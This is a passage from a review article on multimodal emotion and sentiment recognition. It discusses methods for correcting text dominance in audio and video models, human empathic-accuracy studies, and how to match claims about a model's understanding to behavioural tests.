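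On the two sentiment datasets, the weaker encoders barely changed. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an encoder that needs more training from one whose input carries little useful information, and that it would amplify a modality that was pure noise. Their use of Adam to train the sentiment networks also limited the effect, because this optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size and so cancels most of the boost.

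*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) tested four balancing methods, including OGM-GE, on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. On MOSI, using text and video and three sentiment classes, ordinary training scored 74.4%, while the methods and their variants scored between 73.5% and 75.5%. These scores all differ from ordinary training by less than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.7 points on 686 test clips. The method ReconBoost gained 0.8 points on MOSEI, but the gain disappeared with a different optimiser.

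On MOSI with only audio and video, every balancing method did worse than ordinary training. In a related test on the same two modalities, every weighting gave exactly 42.2% accuracy, which suggests that the network was giving the same answer for every clip. The inputs were hand-designed features, and if those contain almost no information about sentiment, balancing the modalities can do little to improve accuracy.

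### When balancing does harm

Kaffeza and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which they knew what each modality contributed. In one, the modality that the network learned fastest was also reliable on new examples. OGM-GE slowed its training, and test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. Slowing the training of text could also lower accuracy if text dominates because it is the best evidence.

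In another task, the fast modality predicted the label perfectly in training but not in the test. OGM-GE slowed its learning here too, this time with good reason, but accuracy was 10.1% with or without the correction. A network can still learn a shortcut eventually, even if it learns it more slowly.

In a third task, neither of two modalities was useful alone, and the network had to combine them to determine which one held the answer. Ordinary training reached 88%. OGM, the version of OGM-GE without the added noise, lowered this to 76% because the losses and gradients did not show that the modalities were useful together. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that losses and gradients measure how fast a modality fits the training data, and that judging its usefulness requires clips held out from training.

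### Giving each modality its own loss

A more direct way round the shared gradient is to have each modality predict the label alone and add these losses to the joint one:

$$L = L_{\text{joint}} + \gamma \sum_m L_m$$

In the earlier example, the audio encoder's own prediction is still 0.5 when the text score is 3, so its own loss produces a correction of 0.5 without weakening the text encoder. Dai and colleagues, Vo and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all use such losses alongside their main methods.

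Training each encoder separately before joining them has a similar effect. In Kaffeza and colleagues' comparison, it worked best whenever text was among the inputs, but the gains were small. With all three modalities, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.7% on MOSI, and seven-class accuracy rose from 44.5% to 44.7% on MOSEI.

Lin and Hu go further and train their network to predict the label from every combination of inputs. They tested it on MOSEI clips, each with some modalities removed at random. The correlation was 0.54 when they used a label-based loss for the incomplete inputs, compared with 0.14 when they only trained the network to make its internal representations of incomplete clips resemble those of complete ones. Yet the same network's audio-only predictions had a correlation of 0.04. Audio had its own loss, so the shared gradient can't be the main reason for that failure. The features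 are a more likely reason.

Training every modality on a clip's overall label can also teach a model false associations. If a speaker praises something sarcastically, the clip is labelled negative, and the text branch learns that praise is negative. Separate labels for each modality avoid this, but few datasets have them. In Wu and colleagues' results on CH-SIMS, these labels accounted for most of the apparent benefit of audio.

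Some researchers instead reward the network for responding to every modality. Hazarika and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Gat, Schwartz, Schwing and Hazan that pushes a classifier towards equal contributions from all its inputs. This directly encourages the classifier to use the other modalities, but equal contributions are the wrong goal when one modality is much more informative. A network can also meet that goal by responding to irrelevant details of the voice or picture.

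### Training with damaged text

Hazarika and colleagues tried to make networks less sensitive to damaged text by including some in training. They zeroed the text vector in 15% of the training clips and added noise to it in another 15%. They then repeated their removal tests on the same five networks.

On intact test clips, F1 changed by between -1.7 and +0.6 points, so they report no real loss in performance. Lin and Hu repeated this training on four networks and found that most scores on intact clips fell. The largest drop in two-class accuracy was for Self-MM on MOSEI, from 82.6% to 79.6%, although its mean absolute error improved slightly.

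The new training protected the networks better against noisy text than against missing text. Before it, they lost 8 to 10 points of F1 when 30% of the MOSEI test clips had noisy text. Afterwards, four of the five lost about a point or less. When the text was missing from 30% of the clips, the networks still lost 6.6 to 8.3 points, or roughly 22 to 28 points on the affected clips alone.

A likely explanation is that noise leaves traces of the original text vector, and a network can learn to use these without using the voice or face. Such a network has little to work with when the text is missing, and the training helped much less in that case. Lin and Hu found that networks trained this way had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.27 on MOSI when 90% of the text was missing. Damaging the text in training mainly improves tolerance to bad text. It's a sensible precaution for a system with unreliable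 transcripts, and it does little harm where text is the best evidence because the network still relies on it.

### Where text wins inside audio language models

Many audio language models consist of a sound encoder attached to a language model that originally processed only text. Ultravox, for example, builds on Llama 3.1. The language model's long training on text alone may partly explain why these audio models favour text.

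Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for where the preference for text arises in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. They gave each model a written sentence and a synthetic recording that contradicted each other on one fact, such as whether "closed" or "open" stations appear in normal font on a map. The model then answered a question about that fact by choosing between the written and spoken versions. The contradictions involved adjectives, negations, numbers and times.

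Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio, but only 47% to 50% of the time when the audio came last. Ultravox followed the text more often than not in either order (56% to 66%). Anyone building on such a model can easily try putting the recording after the transcript, though this won't help with every model.

To look inside, Cho and colleagues identified a "circuit" for each modality, meaning a small share of the model's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. They compared the model's internal activity on a sentence and on its altered version, estimated how much each component affected the answer, and kept the most influential ones. Then they disabled a circuit by replacing its activity with an average. The table shows how often the models followed the audio when the sentences differed in an adjective:

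| Condition | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 33% | 37% |
| Text circuit disabled | 82% | 92% |
| Audio circuit disabled | 13% | 4% |

The model must have retained the information from the audio, because disabling the text circuit made its answers follow the audio. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. That is less certain, because disabling the circuit removes the competing evidence, so the model would rely on the audio even if the text had merely outweighed it. The study also doesn't show that training on text caused the preference, because it includes no model without that training.

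Their correction, back-patching, needs no training. They found that a model's representations of the audio grow more similar to those of text in its later layers. So they run the model once, save its late representations of the audio, and run it again with these inserted into earlier layers, which leaves them more layers in which to influence the answer. Averaged over both models, eight languages and all four kinds of fact, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 35% to 46%.

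Back-patching increases the use of audio, but this is not a gain in accuracy, because neither source is more trustworthy in the test. The recordings also contain different words from the text, and Cho and colleagues did not study tone or emotion. Peng and Nuchged found that models' internal states often contain information about tone that is missing from their answers, so back-patching might also help models use that information. It can't recover tone that the sound encoder has already discarded.

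### Too many video tokens

Omni-modal models have a further problem with video, which they divide into far more tokens (the units that the language model processes) than audio. For an eight-second clip, VITA-1.5 has 2,048 video tokens and 93 audio tokens. Attention weights sum to 1, so even if the video received all the attention, each of its tokens would get about 0.0005 on average. Many of these tokens cover only background. In Emotion-LLaMA, Han and colleagues found attention weights above 0.15 for audio and at most about 0.001 for any video token.

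Their correction, MoSEAR, has two parts. One consists of small trainable modules, called experts, for visual tokens, non-visual tokens and all tokens together. Another network sets the visual expert's weight for each clip, between 0.4 and 0.6. On a separate emotion dataset, this range worked better than fixing the weight at 0.5 or allowing any weight from 0 to 1.

The other part moves attention from audio to video while the model is running. In a transformer, each layer has several attention "heads" that distribute attention independently. MoSEAR does this only in layers where audio gets more attention than video in total, and corrects only the heads that favour audio more than their layer does on average. If the layer's ratio of audio to video is 2 to 1 and one head gives 0.6 to audio and 0.1 to video, the correction changes these to about 0.47 and 0.23, which matches the layer's ratio.

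An older method, PAI, increases the attention to video everywhere. The table compares them on CA-MER, with scores that average accuracy and recall:

| Version | Face is right, audio misleads | Audio is right, face misleads | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 49.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| With PAI | 52.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 |
| With MoSEAR's attention shift only | 52.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| With MoSEAR's experts only | 53.9 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
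| With both (MoSEAR) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 66.8 |

PAI forces balance, which helps when the face is right but hurts in the other two cases. MoSEAR's selective attention shift avoids this harm. Most of MoSEAR's overall improvement comes from the experts, which raise all three scores by similar amounts, while the attention shift does more to narrow the gap between face and audio. In plain accuracy, that gap falls from 12.3 to 6.9 points, which Han and colleagues describe as a fall from 12% to 6%. MoSEAR improves the use of the face, but it is unclear whether it reduces reliance on words in particular, because the audio in CA-MER contains both words and tone.

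### Deciding which modality to trust

CHASE, by Sun and colleagues, also shifts attention, but first estimates how far to trust each modality. A small network called a router makes this estimate from the model's internal state and also predicts how likely the modalities are to conflict. The language model stays unchanged.

Suppose a head's preferences are 0.6 for text, 0.3 for audio and 0.1 for video, while the router's trust levels are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. If the router estimates an 80% chance of a conflict, CHASE moves the preferences 48% of the way towards the router's values, which raises video to about 0.27. With the paper's settings, this multiplies the attention to each video token by about 4 before the model rescales all weights to sum to 1. CHASE also directs extra attention to the most informative parts of the picture.

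For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on EmoMM rose from 44.5% to 50.0%, a gain of 5.4 points:

| Test clips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities agree | 52.1% | 53.2% | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| Modalities conflict | 46.5% | 51.3% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Some modalities missing | 43.3% | 49.3% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

Overall accuracy before the correction is close to the score for clips with missing modalities, so these clips must make up most of the test set and account for most of the 5.4 points. On clips whose modalities agree, F1 fell by almost five points, which suggests that CHASE made the model worse at recognising some of the rarer classes. VITA-1.5 had no such loss.

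Removing the shift between modalities lowered accuracy on conflicting clips by 3.2 points, while removing the extra attention to informative parts of the picture lowered it by only 1.2 points. Choosing the right modality therefore seems to matter more than handling redundant video tokens.

The router learns that choice from EmoMM's separate labels for each modality. Because text is the best guide in the English half of EmoMM and the worst in the Chinese half, the router could do fairly well by recognising the language. A fairer comparison would train a module of the same size on the overall labels alone. CHASE also needs access to a model's internal state, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

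Yu and colleagues' system can leave out modalities entirely. It makes four predictions, from text, audio, video and all three combined, and a separate network learns by trial and error which one to use for each clip. This network receives a reward equal to the prediction's confidence when its choice is correct and a penalty of the same size when it is wrong, so confident mistakes are penalised most.

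Before that choice, the text network learns to imitate the predictions of the audio and video networks. This may improve the text network without increasing the use of the voice and face at test time, because it learns to guess from the words what the other two networks would predict.

On MELD, the full system reached a weighted F1 of 68.8%, compared with 67.0% for text alone and 67.3% for a standard fusion network. Two systems based on large language models scored higher, at 69.2% and 70.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to better understanding of the dialogue's text.

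They also divided the CH-SIMS test set into 149 clips with "severe" conflicts, in which at least one modality's label has the opposite polarity to the overall label, and 308 with "benign" ones. Together these make up the whole test set of 457, so the benign group must include clips with no conflict. The system was right on 72.4% of the benign group and 50.3% of the severe one, compared with 61.8% and 44.1% for the best of three older networks. Its lead on the severe group is about nine clips.

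In severe conflicts, the system used the combined prediction 49% of the time, text alone 25% and audio alone 20%. It can therefore rely more on the voice when the words mislead and still rely on text when text is the best evidence, which a rule of equal contributions would prevent. Kaffeza and colleagues found that the best fixed weighting of the three modalities gave 79.9% accuracy on MOSI, and that picking the best weighting for each clip would give 88.6%. But the second figure depends on knowing the right answer in advance and counts every clip that at least one of several weightings happens to get right, so the gain in a real system should be much smaller.

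## What the test results say about understanding

Several of the models tested so far do well on ordinary clips but follow the words when the voice or face contradicts them. It is tempting to conclude that such a model doesn't understand how the speaker feels. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model would score about as well from the transcript alone.
2. Understanding a speaker's emotion requires sensitivity to the voice and face.
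3. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure that sensitivity, because the words are enough for most clips.
4. So a high score doesn't show that the model understands the speaker's emotion.

This conclusion is about what the evidence shows. Concluding that the model lacks understanding would also require showing that it isn't sensitive to the voice. A good text-only baseline can't show that, since a full model with the same score may still be using the voice. Tests on clips where the words and voice conflict can, but only for the models and kinds of clip tested.

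The second premise is too strong. Someone who reads a letter from a grieving friend can understand the grief without hearing a voice. A more defensible version is that a listener who understands the speaker will respond to a change in delivery when it changes what the words convey. By this standard, a model may use only the words to answer "joy" when someone says "I got the job" in a happy voice, but it should not give the same answer however the sentence is spoken.

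### People rely on words too

Words are often good evidence of what someone feels, and psychologists have measured how much people depend on them. Studies of "empathic accuracy" compare observers' guesses about what a speaker feels with the speaker's own report. Some restrict what the observers can see and hear.

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, filmed pairs of students debating which recent movies had been the most influential. Each speaker then watched the recording and stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, such as "bored" or "Why am I doing this?". The researchers chose 16 of these moments, half thoughts and half feelings. They gave 197 other students excerpts of about 28 seconds and asked them to guess what the speaker had reported.

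Different groups received the full video, the sound, a transcript or the silent picture. Two coders scored each guess from 0 to 2 for its similarity to the speaker's report, so the maximum total was 32. When the researchers shuffled some observers' guesses among the excerpts, the average score was 1.89.

| Observers received | Thoughts and feelings (maximum 32) | Feelings, when told to infer feelings (maximum 16) |
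|---|---|---|
| Full video | 9.06 | 5.20 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 4.56 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 | 3.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 2.94 |

People who read the transcript did about 59% as well as those who watched the full video, measured from the shuffled baseline. Hearing the voice as well as the words helped significantly, but adding the picture to the sound didn't. The groups for the first column had only 13 to 24 people each, and the gap between transcript and silent video could be due to chance.

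Readers of the transcript and viewers of the full video also found the same excerpts easy. Across the 16 excerpts, accuracy from the full video correlated at 0.90 with accuracy from the transcript, but only at 0.33 with accuracy from the silent video. When people were asked only about feelings, these correlations were 0.70 and 0.47, so people may pay more attention to the face when the question is about emotion.

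None of these groups heard the voice without the words. The closest test is a 1999 study by Gesn and Ickes, which Hall and Schmid Mast describe. It kept the picture but filtered the sound so that observers could hear the tone but not make out the words. These observers were far less accurate than people who heard the words, but filtering also distorts the voice, so the study may understate how much people can learn from tone.

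Comparing written guesses with written reports might favour words. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, avoided this by using a slider. Eleven speakers described emotional events from their lives, then watched the recordings and continuously rated how positive or negative they had felt. Ninety-three observers each rated the speakers' feelings in 20 of these recordings in the same way. The average correlation between observers' and speakers' ratings was 0.47 with sound and picture, 0.31 with sound only and 0.21 with picture only.

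Here the picture added much more to the sound than it had in 2007. The 0.31 doesn't separate words from tone, because no group read a transcript. The slider also doesn't remove a possible bias that Hall and Schmid Mast mention, since speakers still hear their own words again while reporting what they felt. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony* also found that observers were more accurate when they had sound.

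*Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) claimed that people judge emotions better from the voice alone than from voice and face together. That advantage is doubtful. When Kraus used another measure of accuracy, three of the five experiments showed no significant difference. A reanalysis of all five, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), concluded that the advantage was too small to matter in practice.

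How much words help depends on whether people say what they are thinking, which psychologists call transparency. According to *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), observers generally do better when speech closely matches thought. In the paper's own study, 326 students guessed the thoughts of nine men in filmed interviews, and guesses closer to the men's words were more accurate. Speakers in CMU-MOSI clips probably say what they think, so it is sensible for both people and models to rely mainly on the words there.

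### When tone outweighs meaning

Other studies find that tone matters more than words. The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech pairs each of five emotions in a sentence's meaning with each of the same five in its tone. *Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* used 50 of its sentences, two for each combination, including "I won the lottery" in a sad voice. Jing and Laban report that tone often influences listeners' ratings more than meaning does. Listeners also can't completely ignore the meaning when judging the tone, or the tone when judging the meaning.

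In *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022) played single Mandarin words to 30 people. The emotion was either in the tone, as when a speaker said a neutral noun sadly, or in the meaning, as when a speaker said a sad adjective neutrally. People responded faster when the emotion was in the tone, and several measures of their brain activity were larger. Language and culture may affect this result, since studies that found the opposite mostly came from Western countries.

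Tone also had the largest effect in *Emotivity in the Voice*, where listeners judged whether a speaker was complaining.

These findings are compatible with the empathic accuracy studies. The tone experiments measure what influences a listener's impression, often using words chosen to be neutral or to contradict the voice. The empathic accuracy studies measure whether the impression matches the speaker's report, using natural speech in which the words often help. Hall and Schmid Mast suggest that people start with the words and turn to other cues mainly when the words are uninformative or something clearly contradicts them.

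If that is right, there are good grounds for defending a model that gets most of its MOSI score from the transcript by comparing it to humans. This defence works poorly for Audio Flamingo 3, which nearly always followed explicit emotional words even when told to judge only the tone.

But people don't always agree about conflicting cues. In *Beyond semantics*, Chinese listeners rated joyful and sad poems read in matching, neutral or contradictory voices. When the voice matched the poem, ratings clustered on the positive side for joyful poems and on the negative side for sad ones, but they were much more scattered when the voice contradicted it. For clips like these, it would be better to compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers than with a single label.

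### A label is an observer's judgement

Most benchmark labels record how speakers came across to observers, so a perfect score would show that a model can predict observers' judgements. Those predictions may be what a user needs, but they would reveal less about the speaker's feelings.

Suppose observers' ratings have a correlation of 0.47 with speakers' own ratings, as in Zaki and colleagues' study, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the observers' ratings. If $r_{MO}$ is the correlation between model and observers and $r_{OS}$ the correlation between observers and speakers, the correlation between model and speakers must lie in the range

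$$r_{MO}\,r_{OS} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MO}^2)(1-r_{OS}^2)}$$

which here runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The model's scores could be almost unrelated to what the speakers say they felt, or could match it much better than the observers' ratings do. Only the speakers' own reports can settle which. Those reports are imperfect too, because people may misremember their feelings or work them out afterwards from the recording.

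### A behavioural standard

The conditional version of the second premise suggests a test. Keep the words of a sentence fixed, vary everything else, and check two things:

- When the tone or expression changes, does the output move in the same direction as listeners' ratings?
- When something irrelevant changes, such as the microphone, the background or the speaker's natural pitch, does the output stay nearly the same?

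For a sentence $t$ in a happy and a sad voice, the change in the model's score is

$$\Delta(t) = F(t, a_{\text{happy}}) - F(t, a_{\text{sad}})$$

In an invented example, listeners rate "I won the lottery" at 2.6 in a happy voice and -0.4 in a sad one, a change of 3.0. They rate "The bus leaves at ten" at 0.8 and -0.6, a change of 1.4. A text-only model's scores don't change with the voice. A model whose scores change by 2.5 and 1.2 is close to the listeners on both sentences. An additive model can't be, because its scores must change by the same amount for both.

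The second question is needed because crude systems can pass the first. A program that treats high pitch as happiness will often adjust its rating in the right direction, since happy speech tends to be higher. But it will also rate people with naturally high voices as happier than everyone else.

The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech has a useful grid of tones and meanings, but its sentences differ from one combination to the next. For a test of models, several speakers would need to record every sentence in every tone, and listeners would then rate the recordings. Since listeners can't completely separate tone from meaning, the test shouldn't require a model to do so.

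Existing results provide a partial test. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, gave several omni-modal models 624 videos from RAVDESS, in which actors say one of two neutral sentences with varying emotions and intensities. The models rated the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 5. With five worked examples, Qwen3-Omni Thinking's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average human rating. The words were no help, so the model must have used the voice or face.

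The scores were less accurate in absolute terms, with a root mean squared error of 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.145 from giving every clip the average rating. The model ranked the performances roughly correctly but used the scale differently from people.

The models varied on the second question. Qwen3-Omni Instruct scored women 0.08 higher relative to men than human raters did on the same scale. For the Thinking version, the difference was 0.002. At least one model therefore responded to the performance without adding much gender bias. Both sentences are neutral, so these videos can't show whether a model uses the delivery to interpret the words. The voice and face also change together, so the result doesn't show which of them the model used.

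Passing a full version of the test would show that delivery affects a model's output much as it affects listeners' ratings, at least for the sentences, speakers and emotions tested. It would not show that the model has feelings, can explain why someone is upset or will respond helpfully. The original argument was about sensitivity to the voice and face, which behaviour can reveal, though anyone who thinks that understanding requires feeling will consider the test irrelevant.

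Failing the test wouldn't prove that a model had missed the tone, given what Peng and Nuchged found in models' internal states.

### Scoring speeches in parliament

Licht also tested the models on a realistic research task, rating speeches from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons. Cochrane and colleagues had previously asked one group of people to rate the speeches' sentiment and arousal from transcripts and another group to rate them from videos. Licht used 314 of the videos as a test set.

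The models gave ratings from 1 to 9. Licht averaged the possible ratings according to the probability the model assigned to each, so a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 became 6.4. These are the correlations with human sentiment ratings:

| Model | Transcript, no examples | Video, no examples | Transcript, five examples | Video, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.869 | 0.599 | 0.899 | 0.573 |
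| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 0.868 | 0.581 | 0.907 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.774 | 0.405 | 0.812 | 0.558 |

Every model did much worse when scoring from video. In the last row, a text-only relative of the omni-modal model scored the transcripts, so that comparison changes the model as well as the input. The first two rows use the same model for both inputs.

Human ratings were a little less reliable for video (0.832, where 1 is perfect) than for transcripts (0.937), but this explains little of the gap. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this difference. For Gemini without examples, the corrected correlations are about 0.90 for transcripts and 0.66 for video.

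Licht concludes that video-based scoring has systematic problems. That may be true, but the transcript and video columns appear to have different targets. Transcript scores are compared with ratings from people who read the speech, and video scores with ratings from people who watched it. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.711.

If Gemini's transcript scores agree with viewers only to the extent that human readers do, their correlation with viewers' ratings would be about $0.869 \times 0.711 \approx 0.62$, almost the same as the 0.599 from video. The video would then have made little difference to how well Gemini predicted viewers' ratings. Comparing the transcript scores directly with the viewers' ratings would settle this without new data.

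This also means that 0.599 isn't evidence that Gemini used the voice or face. A model that used only the words in the soundtrack might do just as well.

Arousal is a better test because the words carry little information about it. The correlation between readers' and viewers' arousal ratings was 0.119. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with five examples, reached a correlation of 0.456 from video, so it probably used some information from the sound or picture. But its root mean squared error was 0.135, worse than the 0.123 from giving every speech the average rating.

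Background noise doesn't seem to be the main problem. Licht filtered the sound and masked everything but the speaker in 150 videos, but the arousal scores did not consistently improve. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What a researcher may claim from such scores

A political scientist who uses Gemini's transcript scores can claim that they closely track how readers judge the sentiment of a speech. The scores are weaker evidence of how the speech came across on video, because human readers and viewers often disagreed. They are even weaker evidence of what the politician felt, because politicians can choose which emotions to display.

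The video-based arousal scores are too inaccurate for claims about individual speeches, but they can still help compare groups. According to human ratings, opposition speakers were 1.05 points more aroused than government speakers on the nine-point scale, after adjusting for party, gender and age. The difference was 0.95 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-Omni's.

Licht then corrected these estimates with design-based supervised learning, which uses a model's errors on a random sample of 75 human-rated speeches to adjust the result for the whole set. Qwen2.5-Omni's estimate rose to 0.65, and the other four models' estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.23. A researcher could therefore report the difference between government and opposition if people have rated a random sample of the same speeches.

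Comparing men and women is riskier. In the same analysis, men were 0.07 points above women in the human ratings but 0.24 points below them in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores. Neither difference is statistically clear, but a bias of that size could easily create a false finding or hide a real one.

Licht reports extremely small p-values for gender bias, but these come from t-tests that treat 120 resamples of the same data as separate observations. Drawing more resamples would make the p-values smaller without adding evidence, so the size of the bias is more informative than the p-values. Licht rightly advises checking the scores against human ratings in each new application, and researchers should do this separately for every group they plan to compare.

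### Matching each claim to a test

The claims below go from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own test as well as the tests for the claims above it. The last column gives a simple system that could pass that claim's tests, so passing them doesn't justify the next claim. All five claims concern observers' judgements. A claim about what speakers feel would need the speakers' own reports as labels.

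| Claim about the model | Test it needs | Simple system that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts observers' labels on this dataset | Accuracy and correlation on new speakers and scripts, compared with a constant answer | A text classifier that relies partly on accidental words |
| Predicts observers' labels elsewhere | The same measures on recordings from a new source and on a shifted test set | A text classifier that relies on words expressing feelings |
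| Uses the voice or face | Changing the voice or face while keeping the words fixed, and counting how many answers change | A text classifier combined with a loudness meter |
| Responds correctly to the voice or face | The behavioural standard, with listeners' ratings and irrelevant changes | An additive model with good encoders |
| Integrates voice and words | Every sentence in every tone, where the model has to beat the best additive model and lose accuracy when EMAP removes its interactions | A model that has learned how listeners combine words and tone, but can't explain why the speaker feels that way |
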